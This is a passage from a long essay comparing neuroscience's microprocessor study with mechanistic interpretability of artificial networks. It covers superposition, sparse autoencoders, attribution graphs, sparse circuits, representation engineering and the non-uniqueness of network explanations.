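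According to the post, Jonas replies that we can't be sure the brain isn't running a vast software layer. This reply is weak on its own, because evidence from brain damage contradicts it for many abilities. But the objection he is answering applies less well to the flexible behavior that cognition researchers study. A monkey can apply a new rule within minutes of learning it, long before its brain could grow new circuits. The prefrontal neurons that Rigotti and colleagues recorded served two different tasks. A lesion there could affect many tasks at once, as lesions do on the chip.

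Defenders of the recording-limits argument can also reply that even the chip study didn't record everything, since it left out the memory that held the program. Strictly, though, the recording did contain the program, because each instruction passed through the chip's wires as it ran. An investigator who knew that instructions arrive as bytes on particular wires could have read the program off, but without that knowledge, treating all the transistors alike, they would have found it very hard to see.

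### What counts as understanding

Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked and judged every method by whether it led to that answer. They consider this knowledge the main advantage of using a chip. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes Jonas saying that "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level". The worry is that the engineers' answer is only one kind of understanding, and one that suits a machine people designed in modules. If brains have no registers or adders, a method's failure to find them in a chip doesn't matter for studying brains.

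SelfAwarePatterns also objects to treating understanding as all or nothing, since science often begins with a rough picture and refines it. By that standard the study had some successes. It found the clock, the read-write signal, the transistors that hold information and some correct influences between regions. Jonas and Kording likewise write that the approaches reveal interesting structure, but they regard locating a function as only the earliest step toward understanding.

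Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, tried to replace these judgments with a formal definition. They build on Lazebnik's idea that understanding a system means being able to fix it. They model a system as a network of nodes that each store a symbol. At every time step, a node updates its symbol by a function of what it has stored, what it receives from the nodes connected to it, and at most one symbol of outside input. An intervention changes one node's function at one time step.

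To show that they have reverse engineered the system, researchers must supply a program that takes a description of a desired behavior and returns a minimal set of interventions that would produce it. The program can use only a limited number of bits, so researchers cannot submit a complete simulation as an explanation. The interventions must be few so that researchers cannot replace the whole system with a different one that behaves as desired.

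The lesion results satisfy a loose version of this test surprisingly well. If the only goal is to stop one game while leaving the other two running, the list of 186 transistors is enough. But Gurushankar and Grover count each change at each time step separately, so a transistor that stays broken for a million steps counts as a million interventions. The list is also useless for almost any other goal, such as making the game subtract points instead of adding them.

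An engineer could make that change by flipping one bit. The instruction bytes for adding and subtracting differ only in that bit, so flipping it as the right instruction arrives turns the addition into a subtraction. To find the bit, the engineer needs to know about instructions and the decoder. Neither the tuning curves nor the clock component would reveal it. The engineers' account of the chip is therefore better, judged by what it allows people to change, and this advantage doesn't depend on their taste for modules.

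The same test could favor population-level explanation in other systems. In the leech, for example, a population analysis led researchers to an effective intervention that the tuning of single neurons had not revealed. An advantage of this test is that it presupposes neither the Sherringtonian nor the Hopfieldian view.

Gurushankar and Grover also prove that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can determine for every program whether its input-output behavior has a given non-trivial property. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever print the number 7. Their result holds even if the investigator can see the function of every node and every connection, so it does not depend on recording limits.

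The theorem implies less about any particular brain or chip. Some individual systems are solvable, and Gurushankar and Grover work through several simple ones, including a toy network based on the brain's reward circuit. The theorem also depends on assumptions about the model, and it applies less clearly to a system with a finite number of possible states, since in principle someone could check them all. In practice, 3,510 transistors that are each on or off allow more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to check. Researchers with complete data would therefore still need good guesses about what to look for.

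### Theory and task design

Several critics think Jonas and Kording left out theory. A reader in the online session asked about a paper by John Krakauer, who later named the Hopfieldian view with Barack, and colleagues, which argued that understanding behavior should come before studying mechanisms. Jonas said that he loved the paper, and that formal descriptions of what a behavior achieves too often get second-class treatment in neuroscience. Pocket's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners* uses the chip study to illustrate a remark by the vision scientist David Marr, who compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone.

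Jonas and Kording concede the point about theory almost completely. They write that better theories could "most obviously have helped", because researchers who knew that processors have adders could have searched for them. The difficulty lies entirely in thinking of the adder, since testing the guess is easy. Suppose a researcher thinks that a block of the chip adds two bytes and gives a nine-bit result, including the carry. A block unrelated to adding would match the right answer to a random problem about 1 time in 512, and would match ten in a row about 1 time in 10²⁷.

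People could think of the right model for the chip because they had already invented the chip. Jonas and Kording say that the range of possible models of the brain is enormous, and that the data for choosing among them come from the same methods that misled them on the chip. They suggest that someone may guess the right model and confirm it if the brain is simple, but that guessing may never succeed if it isn't.

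Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, agrees that a theory of which structures perform which roles was missing, and proposes that the brain's anatomy can supply one. Areas of the cortex differ in their layers and cell types, and these differences limit what each area could be computing. That would narrow the search, but Seol admits that a boundary between two kinds of tissue doesn't reveal an algorithm. A similar step in the chip study, sorting transistors by their connections, found real types but didn't reveal the computation.

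Engineers can trace a feature of a computer down to its transistors because every level of description uses the same two kinds of process, instructions and the reading or writing of data. Coward offers a more specific theory, proposing that brains also have two kinds of process, detecting conditions and recommending behaviors. In this theory, the cortex specializes in detecting conditions, and the basal ganglia do much of the recommending. If this is right, researchers could trace a cognitive process level by level down to neurons. But it is a large assumption that the brain has these two kinds of process, and one could describe a great many systems this way.

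Better task design would also have helped, and Jonas and Kording agree on this too. They say they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. For example, they could have written two short programs, identical except that one adds the two numbers it has loaded and the other only stores them. Any transistor whose removal stopped only the adding program would very probably belong to the adder or to the circuits that switch it on. They could have run custom programs on the chip, but they kept to the games because nobody can give an animal a task that engages a single computation.

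The advice to isolate one computation is in tension with Gao and Ganguli's advice to use harder tasks. An isolated task makes a lesion easier to interpret, whereas a richer one can reveal where the population analysis fails but makes it harder to tell what any one part contributes. This may be one reason why lesion studies and population recordings so often seem to give different accounts of the brain.

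Jonas and Kording wanted the chip to become a standard test for new methods. Researchers in computational neuroscience and AI routinely try new methods on data with known properties, as *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* points out. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) extends the challenge to another specialty by asking whether a tinnitus researcher could understand a microprocessor. But a method tuned to succeed on the 6502 might become very good at finding clocks and registers without helping researchers understand cortex, and Jonas and Kording themselves warn against overfitting. They also mention artificial neural networks, which people have built and still struggle to explain. These networks are closer to a brain than any chip is in that their many simple units acquire their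 connections by learning.

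## What complete access changes in the study of artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its activation. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them slightly, over and over, until the network does well on a huge number of examples. Engineers can therefore build a network that writes computer code without knowing how it does so. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out. Its researchers have much the same problem as neuroscientists, but they can measure anything in the network.

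If recording limits were the only reason to prefer population-level explanation, these researchers should explain networks unit by unit and weight by weight.

### What researchers can see and change

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah concluded that his work on artificial networks was much easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every unit's response to millions of images and later return to the same units, which will not have changed. He also knows the strength and sign of every connection, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain lacks.

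| Kind of access | In a brain | In a network | Effect on the recording-limits argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation | A small sample, except in tiny animals | All units, on any number of inputs | Removes the small sample |
| Exact weights | Usually no wiring; at best a map without strengths | Every connection, with strength and sign | Removes the missing wiring |
| No measurement noise | Missed spikes, blurred calcium signals | The numbers themselves | Removes the noise |
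| Identical reruns | No trial repeats exactly | The same input gives the same activations | Removes the need to average |
| Arbitrary interventions | A few cells, or a whole area | Any unit, group of units or weight | Allows tests of whether a population pattern matters |
| Gradients | None | The effect of a small change in any unit | Allows the same tests, much faster |

Researchers studying artificial networks can record every activation without noise and read the exact weights, so they don't face the limits said to favor population summaries in neuroscience, where researchers see only a small, noisy sample of neurons and don't know the wiring. If network researchers still prefer those summaries, they must have another reason. The recording-limits explanation also assumes that no independent evidence requires population-level explanation. Interventions and gradients don't refute this assumption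 by themselves, but they let researchers look for such evidence directly.

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an activation changes. If an output equals three times one activation minus twice another, the gradients are 3 and −2. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradient for every unit at once. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable. Stimulating every neuron of a larval zebrafish in turn, at the 30-second intervals that Randi and colleagues used in worms, would take about 35 days without a break. (A gradient is reliable only for small changes, however, and researchers still have to check large ones by making them.)

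Olah uses gradients to separate what a unit responds to from what merely accompanies it. He starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes it to raise the unit's activation. Everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, a much stronger claim than a tuning curve supports. If a supposed dog-head unit yields a picture of an ear, the unit probably responds to ears.

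Image networks also have fewer distinct units to study than their size suggests, because units at different positions in the image often share the same weights. Olah estimates that the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct units. Any laboratory can download that network and check a finding about a unit on that same unit, which neuroscientists can't do with a monkey's neurons.

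### From single units to directions

Early studies of deep networks examined individual units in homage to the neuron doctrine, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). This approach worked for some units. InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves, and one that Olah and his collaborators call a car detector.

Many units in artificial networks turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that neuroscientists had found the same in brains, citing the mixed selectivity that Rigotti and colleagues measured in monkeys. A skeptic could suspect that recording more of the monkeys' neurons would have turned up more selective cells. That objection doesn't apply to artificial networks, because researchers can already see every unit.

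Researchers turned to directions across many units. A direction is a list of weights, one per unit, and the strength of a property is the weighted sum of the units' activations. The idea had early success with the lists of numbers that networks use to represent words. Taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives approximately the list for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction.

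Researchers who study artificial networks could observe everything in them from the start, and they still moved from single units toward populations. This is a problem for the idea that population-level explanation belongs to a middle period of partial recording.

### Three features in two units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed superposition as a reason. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a quotation mark.

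The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. The directions of the three features point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2).

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 has an activation of −1/2 for both the second and the third feature, so its activation can't distinguish them. Unit 2's activation can, but it is zero both for the first feature and when no feature is active. Only the two activations together identify every case. More recordings of unit 1 wouldn't help, and neither would a less noisy instrument, because the need for a joint description comes from how the network encodes the features, not from missing data. Choosing different axes wouldn't help either, since two axes can't line up with three feature directions.

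We can measure a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adding the results. When only the second feature is active, this gives −1/2 for the first feature, 1 for the second and −1/2 for the third. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 0, 1 and 0, the exact values of the three features.

The code fails when features coincide. If the second and third features are both fully active, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the same calculation gives each of them a strength of only 1/2. If all three are active, the activations cancel, and the result is the same as for an empty input. These errors matter less when features rarely coincide. If each feature is active in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.7 percent of inputs. If each is active half the time, two or more coincide in half of all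 inputs, which makes the code a bad one.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks can represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then reconstruct it. They had invented the features, so they knew the ground truth. With five features and two units, the network represented only the two most important features when features were often active. When features were rarely active, it represented all five, in overlapping directions. Networks without the step that sets negative values to zero never showed superposition.

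This is the clearest evidence in the debate that a system can need joint description no matter who observes it or how well. But it comes from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalize to real ones.

Superposition also differs from the low-dimensional population codes that neuroscientists usually describe. A neural manifold has fewer dimensions than there are neurons, whereas superposition represents more features than there are units. If the three features in the triangle are active one at a time and equally often, the activity varies by the same amount in every direction. PCA then doesn't single out any feature, and the participation ratio is 2, the maximum for two units. An analyst looking for low-dimensional structure would find none, although the code is orderly.

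There can be intermediate cases between the two kinds of code. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always occurred together and were often active, the networks merged them into their principal component, as PCA would. The researchers also suggest that the features active on a narrow set of inputs may overlap very little, in which case PCA would work well on those inputs. A simple experimental task is a narrow set of inputs, so a brain could use superposition in general and still produce low-dimensional activity in the laboratory, though nobody has shown that it does.

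### How autoencoders find features

In the triangle we chose the directions. In a real network nobody knows them in advance, and researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that they train on the recorded activations of the first. It has many more units than the layer it copies, and training rewards it for reconstructing each activation pattern while using only a few of those units at a time. In symbols, for an activation pattern x,

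a = g(W(x − b) + c),

where a lists the strengths of the candidate features, W, b and c are learned numbers, and g is typically a function that sets negative values to zero. A second set of learned weights turns a back into an approximation of x.

The triangle shows why a reward for sparsity can uncover features. Describing the pattern (−0.5, 0.87) unit by unit takes two numbers. An autoencoder with three units, one for each corner, needs only one number, the strength of the second feature. The same is true for the third feature, so over many inputs the triangle gives the shortest description. Researchers then examine the inputs on which each candidate feature is most active and try to name it.

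The reconstruction is never exact. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a common workaround, in which researchers insert the autoencoder into the original network and add back the part of the pattern that it missed. The combined network gives the same outputs as before, but the added part remains unexplained. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list further faults, including single concepts split across several candidate features. An autoencoder's features are also not unique.

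### Using weights to link features

To explain how a network gets from its input to its output, researchers need to know both what its features are and how they affect one another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, published attribution graphs, a method that uses the network's weights to trace these effects. They first train a variant of the sparse autoencoder to imitate a layer's computation as well as its activations. Then, for a single input, they hold the network's non-linear parts fixed, so that one feature's influence on another equals the first feature's strength times the total weight connecting them.

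Suppose feature A has a strength of 2 and connects to feature C with a total weight of 0.6, while feature B has a strength of 1 and a weight of −0.4. A then raises C by 1.2, and B lowers it by 0.4. Repeating this for every pair of active features gives a graph of how the network handled that input. In one of Anthropic's examples, the network had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, and some features represented the state, an intermediate step that the input didn't supply.

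These graphs combine the two views that Barack and Krakauer set against each other. The nodes are Hopfieldian, because each is a direction, or pattern across many units. The connections between nodes come from the wiring, as a Sherringtonian would want. Researchers had the complete wiring, but they used it to connect directions rather than single units.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method doesn't fully explain attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides which earlier words to draw on. The connections are also too noisy to interpret across inputs, so researchers need a new graph for each one.

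### When single units are enough

Arora and colleagues challenged the assumption that single units are poor components of an explanation. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". A circuit here is a set of units that performs most of the computation for a task.

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average activation and checked how much of the network's preference for the correct verb remained. To measure completeness, they replaced the units inside the circuit instead. Suppose the full network prefers the correct verb by 4 points, and the preference falls to zero when they replace every unit. If the circuit alone keeps 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If removing the circuit leaves 0.2 points, its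 completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Earlier comparisons had suggested that circuits of single units were far larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues found that much of the difference arose because researchers had measured activations after the network mixed the units of a layer together. Measuring just before the mixing made the single-unit circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap, and about 200 units gave nearly perfect scores.

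Researchers with complete access had therefore underrated single units because they looked in the wrong place. That weakens the claim that superposition forces researchers to describe networks by directions. But the test covers only a simple point of grammar, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many units for a person to interpret easily. A list of 200 units that together produce a behavior is far from an explanation in which one unit does one job.

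### Training a network to be legible

Gao and Rajaram's group, at OpenAI, tried to remove the problem during training. They built language models in which most of the weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept across many units. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple two-choice tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing much accuracy. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuits in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

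One circuit determines whether a piece of text in a program is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it sets the answer. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough to draw on a page.

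Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a bracket-detecting signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. For example, with invented numbers, one open bracket in 10 words gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a simple list from a nested one. But two open brackets in 40 words give only 0.05, so the network should mistake the nested list for a simple one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit, and the full network made it on long lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability made it too. This was a demanding test of the explanation because the analysis predicted a failure that nobody had been looking for.

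Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They also had trouble scaling the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing a task first. They deleted one weight, found the places in a body of text where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. A weight passed if its best rule also worked on text the language model hadn't seen. By their strictest measure, 15 percent of the non-zero weights passed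 in one sparse model and 9.6 percent in another, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, so passing is a fairly modest result.

These results support the idea that distributed codes use limited resources efficiently. When training discourages such codes, smaller circuits of identifiable parts appear, but the network needs far more computation to do the same job. Researchers had complete access to both kinds of network, so the difference in how easy they are to interpret must come from the networks themselves.

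The circuits at OpenAI are legible because each unit has only a handful of connections. A cortical cell with 20,000 inputs has far more, although its connections are still sparse in the sense that they come from a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons.

### Representation engineering

Some network researchers adopted the Hopfieldian view outright. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which centers its analysis on patterns across a population of units instead of on units or circuits. They took this position from Barack and Krakauer's account of neuroscience, although they could read every weight in the networks they studied.

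The basic method needs little access to the wiring. A researcher gives the network two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest statements, and compares the average activations. If two units average (3, 1) on the honest statements and (1, 2) on the dishonest ones, the difference, (2, −1), is a candidate direction for honesty. Researchers can measure how far new activity lies along this direction, or add a multiple of it to the activations and see whether the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues classify this work as concept-based interpretability, in which researchers propose a concept and then look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. They warn that the simplest version, measuring a concept without intervening, finds correlations rather than causes.

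Intervening on a direction can achieve something that intervening on a single unit can't. In the triangle, lowering unit 1 by 1/2 would add 1/4 to the measured strength of both the second and third features. Changing unit 1 by −1/2 and unit 2 by √3/2 adds the second feature alone.

The most ambitious recent example is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic. The researchers wanted to find the concepts that a language model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it was about to. For each word in the vocabulary, they used gradients to find the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged the gradients over 1,000 different texts, so that the directions would reflect the word in general and not its use in one passage. (Strictly, the vocabulary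 consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

They then changed the activations along these directions. When told to think of a sport and then name it, the model answered soccer, but it answered rugby if they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction just before it answered. They also gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for Spanish for the one for French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The directions therefore matter for some of the model's computations and not for others, which is more specific than saying that the population represents the language.

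Gurnee and colleagues recorded the full pattern of activity for a concept and split it into the part made up of these word directions and the rest. The word directions typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 percent. This matters for neuroscience because an analyst who used PCA and kept only the largest components could easily have discarded the part that had the most effect on the answer.

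The weights allowed a further check. The next layer of the network amplified the word directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the outputs of single units no more than random directions. Neuroscientists can rarely compare a population pattern with the connections that act on it.

The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. In a broader test, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in prompts that each asked a different question about it. The model gave the answer that matched the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement.

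A Sherringtonian can also correctly point out, as with the worm's trajectory, that every direction is a list of units with a number for each, and that the wiring explains why the next layer responds to it. But the list may contain thousands of units, each contributing to many other directions, and no single unit explains why the answer changed from soccer to rugby.

### Why population descriptions persist

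Recording limits can't explain why network researchers describe their networks by patterns across units. Superposition explains this at least in part, because it makes single units ambiguous however well researchers measure them. It is also the explanation with the best experimental support. Elhage and colleagues produced it in networks whose features they knew, and networks penalized for spreading concepts across units are easier to interpret. The evidence is weakest for large, ordinary language models, where Arora and colleagues found that single units did about as well as autoencoder features.

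Human comprehension sets a different kind of limit. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network to a compiled computer program and argues that people have to split its activations into pieces they can understand independently. For example, a hundred units that are each on or off have about 10³⁰ possible states, but someone who can treat them as 100 separate parts needs only 100 descriptions.

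This explains why researchers want a short description, but not why the description should be about populations. In the sparse models, the short description was about individual units. Descriptions are easier to understand when their parts are few and separable, and superposition would explain why, in ordinary networks, those parts are often directions. The difficulty also doesn't come only from the limits of human patience. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim gave a language model 100 attempts to describe each weight, and it still failed on more than 98 percent of the weights in ordinary networks. A more capable system might find rules that this one missed, or might not need short rules at all.

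Research on artificial networks has clearly borrowed from neuroscience. Among the commentators on the workspace paper were Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a global workspace. On this theory, many specialized processes run in the brain at once, and a person becomes aware of information when a shared system broadcasts it to all of them. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic says their model "inspired much of our work". Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, add that the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the researchers. An earlier Anthropic paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), borrowed the vocabulary of state-space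 analysis for its title.

Borrowed ideas affect what researchers look for. A team that starts from a theory of shared, reportable information will build a tool that finds reportable information. The directions in the workspace paper, for example, are linked to words because the researchers defined them by their effect on words. The same tool would have more difficulty finding population patterns that no word conveniently describes.

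But inheritance doesn't explain the results of the interventions. Swapping soccer for rugby could have left the answer unchanged, and the 93 percent of the pattern outside the word directions could have worked just as well. Inheritance also doesn't explain the move from units to directions, because network researchers first inherited the neuron doctrine, and many gave it up after examining the units.

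## What complete access leaves undecided

Researchers who study artificial networks can read every activation and weight, but they still have to decide which explanation fits the data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence singles out one value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes researchers' tests. If missing data were the main obstacle to explaining a neural system, explanations of a fully visible network should usually be identifiable.

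### Many explanations of one small network

An invented network of four units shows how several explanations can pass the same tests. It receives two inputs, A and B, each on (1) or off (0), and should answer "yes" when exactly one is on. Unit 1 computes A + B, unit 2 computes A + B − 1, unit 3 computes A − B, and unit 4 computes B − A. Each unit turns negative results into zero. The network adds units 1, 3 and 4, halves the total, and subtracts unit 2 to get its output. It answers "yes" if the output exceeds 0.25.

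| Inputs that are on | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

An investigator who deletes units 3 and 4 finds that units 1 and 2 still give every answer correctly, so the network seems to detect whether at least one input is on and then exclude the case where both are. Another investigator deletes units 1 and 2 and also finds every answer correct, so the network seems to detect A alone or B alone. Of the 15 possible groups of units, six (including the whole network) give the right answers on their own.

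The meaning of a unit can be ambiguous too. Unit 1 can be 0, 1 or 2. It signals "at least one input is on" if we put the cutoff between 0 and 1, and "both are on" if we put it between 1 and 2. In a circuit with all four units, either label is consistent with the answers, because units 3 and 4 already determine them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for such alternatives. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on the same exclusive-or problem, small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They ran each circuit as if it were the whole network and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading the units as logic gates that agreed with the activations at every step. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total, not counting trivial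 variants that swap 0 and 1.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places where the network might carry it out. To test a place, they ran the network on one input, copied in some activations from a run on another input, and checked whether the answer changed as it should under the algorithm. Suppose unit 2 of the four-unit network stores whether both inputs are on. If only A is on and we copy in unit 2's value from the run with both on, the output falls from 1 to 0 and the answer becomes "no", as predicted. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

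A stricter test would rule out some of these explanations. Both two-unit circuits in the invented network fail the completeness test that Arora and colleagues used, because the network still works without either one. The network is best described as solving the problem in two ways at once. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this kind, and found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. But a stricter test of circuits doesn't determine which of hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit is right.

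As Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Starting from circuits, they found no network with exactly one explanation. These counts are too low, because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network.

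Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Performing more tasks may leave a network less room for redundancy, so language models, which perform many, might be less ambiguous than these small networks. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

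### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders were meant to find the natural parts of a network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether they produce a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. In their example, a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn these six features and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one. Training rewards using few features at a time, so the larger autoencoder tends to learn the combinations instead of the six features the network has.

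Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with between 768 and 98,304 features each. The larger autoencoders contained information that smaller ones lacked. For example, 657 of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, including a feature for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. But many features in the larger autoencoders were combinations. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on one autoencoder's features, the feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

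A language model that saw only descriptions of such parts picked the right original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. The parts accounted for about 55 percent of the variance in the original directions, so the split is only partial. Leask and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing whichever size suits the task, but then the list of features depends partly on the researcher.

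Two autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction within about 46 degrees of it. Such a match is unlikely to happen by chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Much longer training reduced this unstable group to about 8 percent, but training beyond that didn't reduce it further.

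Deleting the unstable features damaged the network's predictions far less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features because they were active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they covered much the same region of the space every time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and the features the autoencoders found there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of axes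 describe the same plane about equally well, and the random starting values determine which set a run reaches.

This resembles Barack and Krakauer's claim that trajectories stay the same whichever neurons the experimenter samples. In both cases, a pattern across units persists while its parts change. But the region that the unstable features shared took up roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions, so agreement about it is easier to reproduce than agreement about individual features, and rules out fairly little. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their artificial example shows one way instability can arise, not that every unstable feature in a real model arises that way.

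### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analyses of the time found places in the salmon that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false positive 5 percent of the time, 10,000 tests on a dead salmon will produce about 500 false positives.

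*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in artificial networks. Its simplest example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. Although the network was untrained, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these weak correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, probably for a different reason. Random weights still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and words like "wonderful" and "dreadful" predict sentiment. The classifier correctly shows that the activations contain this information, but researchers would be wrong to conclude that the network works out the sentiment.

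Jonas and Kording could use the microprocessor to check whether their methods found a mechanism that was there. Random networks are a useful complement because they have learned nothing, so any learned mechanism a method finds in one is a false positive.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on sparse autoencoders. They compared trained models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, with copies whose weights they had randomized. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, based on examples. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to tell correctly marked words from wrongly marked ones.

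In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. A control that gave each word a new random code every time it occurred scored near chance. A feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe accurately even if the network has learned nothing about days of the week. The score measures how well a description fits a feature, but researchers had often taken it as evidence that the feature was worth describing.

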